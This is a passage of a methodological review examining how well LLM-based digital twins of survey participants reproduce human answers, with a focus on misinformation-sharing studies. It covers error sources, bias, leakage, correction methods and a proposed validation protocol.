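*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured how much of the twins' error is due to this inconsistency. It split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from that average. It then used 49 questions that people answered twice to divide the variation in these deviations into three parts.

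| Source of the deviation | Share |
|---|---|
| The person answers higher or lower than others in general | 6.4% |
| The person has a lasting reaction to this particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise that changes from one occasion to the next | 38.8% |

None of the 49 questions was about news, but the same division applies to sharing news. Someone's general willingness to share belongs in the first row, and a love of heavy metal that makes them share the nursing home story belongs in the second.

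Twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the lasting reactions to particular questions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of those reactions, so most of what the twins miss is not noise.

Ahn and colleagues also reanalysed 18 of Peng and colleagues' 19 studies. Full twins explained 4.4% of the variation in people's deviations, compared with 2.2% for demographics-only personas and 0.1% for empty ones. The full twins' figure fell below 0.04% when the researchers assigned each twin's answers to a different person, so it was not due to chance. Giving everyone the average human answer was still slightly more accurate than using the twins (76.9% against 75.8%). Unlike the twins, that method needs human answers to the new question, so it can't replace them.

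Twins seem to diverge from people both because their personal data lacks relevant information and because the language model fails to use some of what is there. Ahn and colleagues gave the same data to a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, which had also learned from other participants' answers to each question. It explained 9.0% of the variation, twice as much as the twins did. The data therefore contains information that the language model misses, but even 9.0% is low. Peng and colleagues ran a similar test with a model made of many decision trees. Even after training on 650 people's answers to a question, its predictions correlated with other people's answers at less than 0.29. The twins did as well as this model did when trained on about 180 people's answers, which is respectable given that they need no answers to the new question.

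The relevance of the data matters a great deal. The lasting reactions that twins recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation in people's deviations on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on the 29 questions outside that task, where people's lasting reactions were almost as strong. Similarly, Zhang and Ma (2026) found in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* that giving the model only the most relevant survey answers predicted personality nearly as well as giving it everything. The Twin-2K-500 survey contains nothing about news or social media, so it may be the wrong data for predicting who shares what.

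### Stereotyping

Peng and colleagues conclude that twins rely too heavily on demographics, because full twins answer more like demographics-only personas than like empty personas or real people. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a full persona begins with the same 14 demographic facts and some resemblance is inevitable.

A better test is whether demographics predict the model's answers more strongly than they predict people's. In July 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng ran this test in *When Synthetic Users Fail* on US social attitudes and on values in 63 countries, using two Claude models and two Llama models. In one example, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. The models exaggerated group differences at least slightly for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger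 models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

Such errors could mislead someone choosing an audience for a fact-check. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to decide which group to target, they chose the wrong group in half of the US cases and most of the cross-cultural ones. The models also predicted individuals' answers no better than a table of the most common answer in each demographic group. On the cross-cultural questions, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than such a table.

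These models received only demographic facts, so they had little else to distinguish people by. Full twins can do better, as shown by a question about feeling a lack of control in Peng and colleagues' emotion study. The correlation with people's answers was 0.105 for demographics-only personas and 0.555 for full twins. So stereotyping is not inevitable when the personal data is relevant to the question.

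### Uneven accuracy, ideology and respectable answers

Twins are more accurate for political moderates, and also for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because training text contains more writing by or about some groups than others. But these groups may simply give answers that are easier to guess. Comparing the accuracy of the twins with that of the average human answer, separately for each group, would help distinguish these explanations. If the average is also more accurate for people with higher incomes, the twins' greater accuracy for them is only weak evidence about training text.

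Besides leaning left, twins have ideological biases that Peng and colleagues describe as "pro-human" and "pro-technology". Twins were more likely than people to say that others are fair and can be trusted. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and less likely to see targeted advertising as intrusive. The pattern has exceptions. For example, twins rated ideas as less creative when the ideas came from humans.

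Richer data may not fix this bias. Columbia DAPLab, a research group that includes several of the twins' creators, reports a "blue-shift", in which richer persona descriptions lead to more progressive answers.

Many of the twins' opinions are also the more respectable ones. When asked about organ donation, 71% of twins chose to be donors, compared with 59% of people. Developers train chat models to be helpful and agreeable, and a model may stay that way when it plays someone else. That would help explain why twins' answers correlate less with people's on questions that have a respectable answer.

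This explanation works better for direct questions about values than for decisions about sharing headlines. Twins said they cared more about accuracy than people did, which is the socially desirable answer. Yet without a reminder about accuracy, they were more willing than people to share false headlines.

The evidence is mixed on whether training models as assistants makes twins diverge from people. *Synthetic Personalities* cites results on the Psych-201 benchmark, where this later stage of training made models from several families behave less like people. But Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared versions of OLMo 3 from different stages of training and found no general trend. The effect may depend on the task.

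### Too much knowledge and too few mistakes

A language model asked to imitate someone with limited knowledge still has its own knowledge. In Peng and colleagues' studies of marketplace fees and recommendation systems, twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly. Twins also failed to show the attraction effect, in which people choose a product more often when the options include a clearly worse version of it, although the 501 people in that study did show the effect.

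Zhang and Ma found the same tendency in newer models. In one classic experiment, people see a high or low number before guessing how many African countries there are, and their guesses drift towards that number. The number barely affected the twins' answers, and with Qwen 2.5 Max as the base model, 99.95% of them gave the correct answer, 54. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, 0.2% to 9.4% of twins refused it, depending on the model, compared with about 45% of people typically. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) also found that twins wrote in a more deliberate, analytical style than the people they were modelled on.

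This distortion may be partly fixable. Most models reproduced between five and seven of the 16 effects that Zhang and Ma tested, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. It may be better at imitating human mistakes, or it may just have memorized more of the published experiments.

### Leakage from published experiments

Peng and colleagues' main evidence of leakage is their study of default effects, with 600 people and their twins. The table gives the effect in each scenario as a regression coefficient, where zero means no effect.

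| Scenario | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, original wording | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Green energy, changed company names | 0.50 | 0.14 |

When donation was the default, 88% of twins remained donors, compared with 61% of people. The twins matched the famous published result but not the people they represent, as one would expect from leakage. Twins' responses to accuracy reminders showed a similar pattern.

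The green energy scenario is weaker evidence than it seems. Peng and colleagues call it novel in their main text, but according to their supplement, it is a published experiment with only the company names changed. That experiment could easily have been in a model's training text too. The twins' effect was also close to significance (p = 0.08), so there may have been one. The organ donation study is probably much better represented in training text, which may be the real difference between the two scenarios.

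Leakage also can't fully explain the results, because models often fail to reproduce famous findings. In Zhang and Ma's tests, all but one of the models reversed the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of money already spent. In the question about African countries, information about the right answer seems to have influenced the models more than any information about how people usually respond. A stronger test of leakage would present the same effect in its original wording, in new wording and in a newly invented setting. If twins matched people equally well in all three, leakage would be an unlikely explanation.

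Experts can't reliably foresee these errors. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of their experiments. The human effect fell within the margin of error of the group's predictions in all five, but the twins' effect fell outside it in three.

### When one changed detail implies others

An experiment should change one thing and hold the rest constant. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that this is difficult with a language model because it fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Zhang and Ma use age to illustrate the problem. If a prompt describes someone as 65, the model may answer as if they were also retired, in worse health and on a different income. Comparing this person with a 30-year-old is then confounded, because a researcher can't attribute the difference in answers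 to age alone.

A full persona should reduce this problem for facts about the person, since it states their age, income and employment, but it does nothing for facts about the story. If a researcher raises a story's likes from 20 to 2,000, a person may see only a bigger number, while the model may infer that the story is funnier, more recent or already popular with the persona's friends. This could be one reason that likes influenced the twins so much more than they influenced people. The twins' correlations were lower on questions whose wording varied between participants, which fits the theory but doesn't prove it.

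To test for confounding, a researcher could state the missing details in the prompt, such as the story's date and how funny other readers found it. If the effect of likes shrank, the model had probably been inferring those details from the likes. If it stayed the same, the twins would be overreacting to popularity.

### Starting opinions

Two 2026 studies of how simulated people change their minds traced much of the error to the opinions the simulations start with. Pohl and colleagues had 391 people in the UK rate their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and rate their views again. Six language models then simulated each person, using demographics, personality traits and familiarity with the topic.

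When the models also received the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant bias. When they had to guess it, all six got the distribution of starting opinions wrong, and their final opinions were biased too. Removing the demographics and personality traits had no consistent effect, so the starting opinion mattered more than the rest of the description.

The success with real starting opinions is limited, however. People often kept their opinion after reading the comments, so a model could do fairly well by repeating the one it was given. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias (0.01 points on a five-point scale) because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but it missed individual answers by 0.82 points on average. All six models changed their opinions more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and their rankings of how convincing the comments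 were had almost no relation to people's.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found similar problems when simulating people who could see what others believed. They simulated 341 participants who had rated true or false statements on immigration or on oil and fuel. The best of 12 open models reached a correlation of only 0.31 with people's initial beliefs. Most models also moved towards the beliefs of those around them more readily than people did. A simulation of how a rumour spreads could therefore start with the wrong beliefs and exaggerate how quickly beliefs converge.

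### Do newer models help?

Peng and colleagues repeated their 19 studies with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro as the base model. None significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. The best overall results came from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0, which makes a model's answers less random. That setting raised the correlation with people from 0.197 to 0.232 and accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752.

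The comparison may slightly favour GPT-4.1, which did better with randomness removed. GPT-5 didn't allow that setting, and the researchers followed Google's advice to leave Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 1. Even so, a large improvement from either of the other two models would probably have been visible.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on a question that should suit them. In an earlier study, 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each side overestimated the other's hostility by 24 to 38 points, depending on the measure. The table shows each model's error in estimating these gaps and how well it predicted differences between people within a party.

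| Earlier → later model | Average error in the gaps | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini → GPT-5.4 | 44.8 → 23.3 | 0.190 → 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 → 69.4 | 0.017 → 0.111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0 → 15.8 | 0.195 → 0.187 |

The later models were better at estimating averages, although GPT-5.4's error was still more than half the size of a typical gap. They improved much less at telling people apart, and Qwen did not improve at this at all. Richer descriptions had mixed effects. When Wang and colleagues simulated Twin-2K-500 participants on the same questions, replacing the party label with a summary of the whole profile reduced GPT-5.4's error from 26.1 to 23.7 points but raised Qwen3.8's from 23.8 to 29.2.

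Stronger models also do well at simulating whole populations. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 got the direction of differences between groups right 82.9% and 80.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Such results are useful to a researcher who wants to know which group is more sceptical, but they don't show whether a model can imitate a particular person.

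The negative results cover different models and different amounts of personal data.

| Test | Newest models covered | Information about each person |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 19 studies | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | Full persona |
| Zhang and Ma | DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B | From no personal data to a rich profile |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Qwen3.8-27B | Party, nine basic facts or a profile summary |
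| Pohl and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | Demographics, personality and starting opinion |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B | Demographics |

No one appears to have published a rerun of Peng and colleagues' two news-sharing experiments with a model released in 2026. The strongest current models might do better, but the results so far give little reason to expect that a generally more capable model will automatically be a better twin.

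### Does training on human answers help?

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, might teach it to answer like particular people. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 surveys, using examples that left the answers out of the question and gave them in the response. They trained one model for everyone and still included each person's data in the prompt.

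Ahn and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the typical spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but most of the added variation did not match how people varied. The fine-tuned twins recovered less than half as much of people's lasting reactions to particular questions as the twins had before fine-tuning, and their average answers moved further from the human averages. A researcher who checked only whether the answers varied too little would have concluded that fine-tuning had solved the problem.

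Centaur is a broader model, built by training Llama 3.1 70B on 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In Peng and colleagues' tests, it was more accurate than the original Llama model but did worse than GPT-4.1. Centaur was trained to answer one question at a time, whereas the studies presented many at once, and it wasn't trained to use a description of a person. Its result is therefore a weak test of what a purpose-built twin could do.

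A more general difficulty is that training can teach a model more about particular studies than about people. Developers trained a model called Socrates on 170 social science studies and held back another 40. Ahn and colleagues found that one version explained 7.6% of people's deviations in the studies it had trained on but only 0.7% in the held-back studies, where an ordinary GPT-4o mini explained 1.8%.

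Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its answers using data from real people, as *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) proposes. Zhang and Ma tried several such corrections on personality scores. Correcting the average for each question largely removed the difference between twins' and people's average scores, but barely changed the correlation between the two sets of scores across individuals. Adjusting the twins' answers to match the human distribution lowered that correlation. These methods can correct a biased average but can't supply information about individuals that the original answers lack.

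### The case for better twins

The strongest evidence for optimism comes from Park and colleagues' interview twins. When run on Claude Opus 5.5, they predicted people's answers clearly better than guessing the most common answer would, but the Twin-2K-500 twins did no better than guessing the average human answer. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls an earlier version of the interview study the best evidence that an AI copy can match a particular person, but notes that the study tested only answers to questionnaires and tasks.

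A better base model may explain part of this success, but the interviews probably matter more, since giving the same model only demographics helped little. The interviews also covered material close to many of the scored questions, which fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that twins do best when the personal data is closely related to the question. *AI-Moderated Interviews* adds some support, since full personas helped GPT-5 Mini predict ratings of marketing mailers more accurately.

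More data of the same kind seems less promising. When Peng and colleagues condensed each persona from about 128,000 characters to 13,000, replacing long personality tests with scores and percentiles, the twins performed about as well.

A more promising approach for misinformation research would be to ask people which stories they recently shared, with whom and why, and to give their twins the answers. The answers might show, for example, that someone sends absurd animal stories to a sister but checks political news before posting it. Nobody has yet published a test of such twins on new headlines. If they still couldn't distinguish keen sharers from reluctant ones, missing data would be a much less convincing explanation for why twins diverge from people.

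## How can a researcher check whether twins are good enough for a given study?

The right check depends on what a researcher wants from the twins, because an error that ruins one study can be harmless in another.

| Purpose | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Predicting what one person would share | Each twin's answers and those of its own human |
| Estimating average willingness to share | The averages of the two groups |
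| Estimating the effect of an accuracy reminder | The change between conditions |
| Choosing or wording survey questions | The order in which questions rank, or the trouble people have with them |
| Simulating how a story spreads | How often people share, how much they differ and who is connected to whom |

Some studies, such as those of people who share stories they don't believe, also depend on how answers relate to one another. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that simulations can predict a person's answers to individual questions well and still misrepresent how attitudes vary together.

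### When the level is wrong but the effect is right

If twins rate every headline half a point too high, with or without an accuracy reminder, their average ratings are wrong, but the measured effect of the reminder is correct because the error cancels out. Something close to this happened with Peng and colleagues' gratitude task, which raised ratings of feeling uplifted by nearly the same amount in people and twins, although the twins started about half a point lower.

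Peng and colleagues make the same argument from their study of hiring algorithms, in which 999 people and their twins each read four job postings. Two postings, selected at random, said an algorithm would screen applicants, and the other two said the hiring team would. Participants then rated their agreement with eight statements about each job, from 1 to 7. The twins' effects below are sums of the published regression coefficients.

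| Statement | People's average | Twins' average | Effect of algorithm: people | Effect of algorithm: twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would apply | 3.34 | 3.48 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| I would be hired | 3.46 | 4.22 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Hiring will move at a reasonable pace | 5.01 | 4.55 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| I will get clear communication | 4.89 | 4.79 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| The policies are fair | 4.88 | 4.59 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
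| I will understand the job and culture | 5.20 | 4.70 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| Hiring will identify the best applicants | 5.05 | 4.60 | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| The firm encourages social interaction | 4.61 | 4.05 | −0.59 | −0.09 |

The twins' averages differed significantly from people's on all eight statements. But on the first three, the effect of the algorithm did not differ significantly between twins and people. Peng and colleagues conclude that experiments on twins can recover a true effect even where the twins' averages are wrong.

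That is true in principle, but this study is weak evidence for it. The twins hardly reacted to the algorithm on any statement, so they matched people only where people hardly reacted either. On the other five statements, the twins showed 11% to 15% of the human effect.

### Could a simulation pass by ignoring the treatment?

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, propose a simple check for this problem. A researcher first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference between the simulated and human effects. The simulation passes if the 90% confidence interval for that difference lies within the margin. The researcher then asks whether a simulation that always predicted an effect of exactly zero would also pass. It would if:

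size of human effect + (1.645 × its standard error) < margin

For willingness to apply for the job, the left side is 0.11 + (1.645 × 0.05) = 0.19. A researcher who accepts errors of up to 0.2 points would therefore also accept a program that ignored the hiring algorithm. The same is true of the other two effects that the twins supposedly recovered. For social interaction, the left side is 0.66, so the program would fail, as the twins do.

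*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the actual effects in an archive of 70 survey experiments. Shao and colleagues applied this check to 156 effects from the archive, with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 of them, fewer than the 72 passed by predicting zero every time.

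GPT-4's predictions did contain information about the effects. They passed on 16 effects where a prediction of zero failed, while an equally noisy simulation that didn't respond to the treatments would be expected to do so on only 1.6. A researcher could not have learned this from the total number of passes.

Newer models can have the same problem. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments that told people how many others shared their concern about climate change or wanted action on it. The model passed on three of four measures of what people intended to do, but a prediction of no effect would also have passed on all three. People's beliefs about what others think shifted by 0.351 standard deviations, while the model's answers shifted by 0.065.

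A simulation that shows no effect is especially likely to pass when the study tests accuracy reminders, because their effects on people are so small. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, rating accuracy raised people's discernment by 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.10. With a margin of 0.25 points, a simulation in which the rating had no effect would pass, while the actual twins, whose discernment rose by 0.61 points, would fail.

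Running more twins can't make up for a small human sample. Shao and colleagues calculate that a comparison with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations needs more than about 136 people in each of two conditions, and a margin of 0.1 needs more than about 540. With fewer people, even a perfect simulation could not pass.

### Two ways to justify simulated answers

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two strategies for drawing conclusions about people from simulated answers. In the first, a researcher argues that the model's answers are interchangeable with people's, usually by showing that the two agree in some cases and then using the model alone in similar ones. In the second, the researcher collects some human answers in the new study and uses them to correct the model's.

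Interchangeability assumes that the twins' agreement with people is not due to leakage, and that replacing people's answers with the model's does not change the quantity being estimated. The second assumption usually fails if the model's errors are related to the variables under study. Suppose a model overstates Republicans' willingness to share a story by 0.3 points and understates Democrats' by the same amount. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is correct, but the gap between the parties is wrong by 0.6 points.

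High accuracy on individual cases doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet a regression estimate based on its labels was off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors, a researcher would need people to answer the new questions, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

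Published evidence that models can stand in for people often comes from lenient tests too. Hullman and colleagues discuss a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Of 53 studies in a review they cite, only one compared models with people on scenarios that were new to the model.

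A researcher can partly get around leakage by defining the whole pool of headlines in advance and choosing at random which ones people will rate. The twins' accuracy on those headlines is then a fair estimate of their accuracy on the rest of the pool, even if the model has memorised some of the headlines. The estimate does not apply to headlines outside the pool.

The correction strategy doesn't require accurate twins, but it assumes that the people who answer come from the same population as the larger group of twins, or that the researcher can weight them to match. It also assumes that the model wasn't trained on these people's answers and that enough people answer to estimate the twins' error.

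Hullman and colleagues see less risk in using simulations only to choose what to test on people, since the conclusions are then based on human data. A biased model can still lead the researcher to waste effort testing for effects that don't exist.

### How the correction works and what it gains

In its simplest form, the correction adds the twins' average error back to their overall average:

corrected average = average of all twins + average of (human − twin) in the paired sample

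Suppose 2,000 twins average 3.1 on willingness to share. The researcher surveys a random 200 of the people the twins are based on. These people average 2.7 and their twins average 3.0, so the twins' average is 0.3 too high. Subtracting 0.3 from 3.1 gives a corrected average of 2.8. This is slightly above the 2.7 from people alone because the 200 twins average less than all 2,000 do, which suggests that the random draw included too many reluctant sharers.

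The same estimate can be written with a weight, λ, for how much the twins count:

corrected average = people's average + λ × (average of all twins − average of paired twins)

With λ = 1, this is the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the twins. The best weight is the correlation between people and twins, *r*, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations (people's divided by twins'). With that weight and unlimited twins, the only uncertainty left comes from the part of people's answers that the twins can't predict:

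variance = (1 − r²) × variance from people alone

A sample of *n* people is then as precise as a sample of *n* ÷ (1 − *r*²) people would be without twins. The figures below are illustrative, not results from a study. The lower correlation is about the average across Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, and the higher one is from their question about feeling a lack of control.

| Correlation between people and twins | 1,000 people plus unlimited twins are worth |
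|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,042 people |
| 0.555 | 1,445 people |

At a correlation of 0.20, using the twins lets a researcher recruit 42 fewer people. The correlation would have to be about 0.71 to double the value of the human sample.

The weight given to the twins also affects precision. If the correlation is 0.20 and the twins' answers vary half as much as people's, a weight of 1 makes an estimate from 1,000 people only as precise as one from about 950 people without twins. The estimate is still unbiased.

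The supply of full twins is also limited, because each one requires a person who has completed a long survey. If a researcher could recruit 1,000 of the 2,058 people behind Twin-2K-500, only the twins of the other 1,058 would add new information. At a correlation of 0.20, adding those twins would make the estimate about as precise as one from 1,021 people.

Actual gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were as informative as 11,275 human decisions at most. Another study, which used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys, gained up to 14%. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) argues that even biased answers may deserve some weight when the human sample is small. That is reasonable, but a small sample also makes it harder to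 estimate the right weight.

These gains are easy to confuse with an LLM's "equivalent sample size", which Gao, Han and Liang define in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* as the amount of data from the task itself that a machine learning model would need to match the LLM's accuracy. Peng and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found that their twins matched a statistical model trained on about 180 people's answers. Their finding doesn't mean that the twins can replace 180 people in a survey.

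### Small errors grow when stories spread

A simulation of spread is harder to validate because an error in how often people share compounds at every step. In the no-task condition of the accuracy reminder experiment, 45% of people and 53% of twins were likely to share a false headline, among those willing to share such news at all. The confidence intervals overlap (39% to 50% for people and 46% to 60% for twins), so a researcher might dismiss the gap.

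Now suppose that every share reaches two new people. The expected number of further shares is:

people: 2 × 0.45 = 0.90

twins: 2 × 0.53 = 1.06

If a story starts with 1,000 shares, the tenth round of sharing adds about 350 shares among people, where the story is dying out, and 1,790 among twins, where it is still growing.

The result also depends on how the researcher treats refusals. The percentages above leave out everyone who said they would never share such news, about 40% of people and 55% of twins. If those respondents stay in the network and never share, the sharing rates fall to roughly 27% for people and 24% for twins. If each share now reaches four others, the expected number of further shares is 1.08 for people and 0.95 for twins, so this time the story grows among people and dies out among twins.

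Real networks are also less uniform than this. A few people who share readily and have many followers can keep a story spreading, and a set of twins that vary less than real people do is likely to lack them.

Published simulations don't always include a human comparison that would catch these errors. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite ten news articles while playing 21 personas, such as a young parent, a religious leader and a medical expert. Each article passed through a chain of 30 rewrites. After each rewrite, another language model checked how many of ten factual questions about the original article could still be answered correctly from the new version.

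The score is the number of lost answers, averaged over the chain. In the paper, an average of up to 1 counts as a "factual error", up to 3 as a "lie" and anything higher as "propaganda". When the same persona did all 30 rewrites, 66 of the 210 combinations of persona and article counted as propaganda. The young parent had the worst average, at 5.48, while experts and investigative journalists stayed below 2.

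The auditor compares each version with the original article, not with versions people wrote. Maurya and colleagues motivate the simulation by citing an analysis of 126,000 stories on Twitter, in which false news spread faster and farther than true news, but that analysis doesn't test the simulation. A score of 5.48 therefore isn't evidence that young parents distort news.

The scoring also treats omissions as misinformation. A rewrite that dropped five true details and added nothing false would score 5, which counts as propaganda. And every agent passes the article on, so the simulation can't show which stories people wouldn't share. A better test would give the same articles to chains of people, let them stop whenever they liked, and compare what they changed and where the chains ended.

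### Predictions made before people answer

The most convincing way to rule out leakage of the results is to record a model's predictions before the human answers exist. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, did this with an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They built a twin of each of 1,271 participants in the 2025 survey from their demographics and answers to 258 questions. They then used GPT-4.1 to predict the twins' answers to 22 questions new to the 2026 survey, and preregistered the predictions in July 2026, before 1,161 residents took the survey.

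To find out whether twins could help choose questions, the researchers tested how well the twins ranked them. The last column shows how well two random halves of the human sample agreed, which is a rough guide to the best possible result.

| Ranking of the questions by | Twins and people | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
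| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

These are good results for averages and for three of the four group differences. Memory can't explain them, and two simpler predictions based on the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19 for the averages. The failure on ideology is harder to interpret because conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local questions that even the two halves of the human sample barely agreed.

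The twins were much worse at reproducing the answers themselves. The distribution of their answers differed significantly from people's on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of twins but 16% of people said they walked a few times a week. On a separate question, the twins predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56% of people said they knew nothing about it.

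A misinformation researcher could similarly use twins to drop headlines that nearly everyone would refuse to share. These results don't support using twins to find headlines that divide people in general, or conservatives from liberals. Bafna and colleagues also tested twins only for choosing questions, not for detecting confusing wording. A model that interprets every question correctly may be bad at predicting what confuses people.

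A prediction challenge can apply the same idea to treatment effects. Bafna and colleagues cite Pfänder's Silicon Sample Benchmark as an example. The benchmark appears to be based on a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many interventions against the same control group. The megastudy's plan, *Preregistration* (2026), describes 20 short texts, selected by the organisers from 107 submissions, that are meant to strengthen Americans' trust in climate scientists.

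This test is demanding because all 20 texts have the same goal, so a model has to predict which texts raise trust most, not just that information raises it. No results from the benchmark appear to be public yet. When they are, readers will need to know how reliable the human ranking is, since the effects of 20 similar texts may be too close together to rank.

### A protocol for a sharing study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether twins can stand in for people in an experiment on accuracy reminders and false political headlines. The following steps would test this fairly.

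1. Choose the result that has to match and the acceptable error. Here it is the change in discernment. If the true human gain is about 0.2 points, a margin of 0.1 would be strict enough to catch a simulation that ignores the reminder. But it would need at least 700 or so people per condition, judging by the precision that Peng and colleagues achieved with about 250.

2. Write new headlines. The true ones should report events from after the model's training, and the researcher should invent the false ones. Half should favour each party, and trusted and distrusted sources should appear equally often with true and false stories. The researcher then draws the headlines for the human test at random from this pool.

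3. Fix the model, prompt, settings and exclusion rules, and file the twins' answers before any person responds. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared 252 defensible set-ups and found that they matched human data to very different degrees. A researcher who tries enough of them will probably find one that fits by luck.

4. Recruit a random sample of the people behind the twins and put each person in the same condition as their twin. For most researchers this means building their own twins, which would also let them ask about past sharing. If they recruit extra strong partisans, they need to record each person's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly.

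5. Run the same experiment with empty personas, to see whether the personal data adds anything. Demographics-only personas and a simple statistical model are also useful comparisons, and *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) notes that most studies leave out the statistical one.

The researcher should then look beyond the main result, since twins can get it right for the wrong reasons.

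| Check | What to compare between people and twins |
|---|---|
| Variation | The spread of ratings for each headline, and how many fall at either end of the scale |
| Refusals | The proportion of lowest ratings, and of respondents who would never share such news |
| Belief against sharing | How many would share a headline they rate as false, and how many believe one they would not share |
| Party | The reminder's effect on liberals and conservatives, separately for headlines that favour each side |

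For the belief check, a researcher can ask twins about belief and sharing in separate prompts, as in the study by Choi and colleagues. People's answer to one question can affect their answer to the other, so it would be better to ask them about belief in a later session, or to ask a separate group and give up the comparison within individuals.

The party check may need more people than the main test, because each subgroup is smaller than the full sample. If the researcher can't afford to recruit more people, a wide confidence interval for strong conservatives should count as missing evidence, not as a pass.

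If the twins fail, the human answers are still usable, either alone or with the twins as a correction. If they pass, the result applies only to that version of the model and that pool of headlines. Researchers would need another sample of people to test a new model or a different kind of story.
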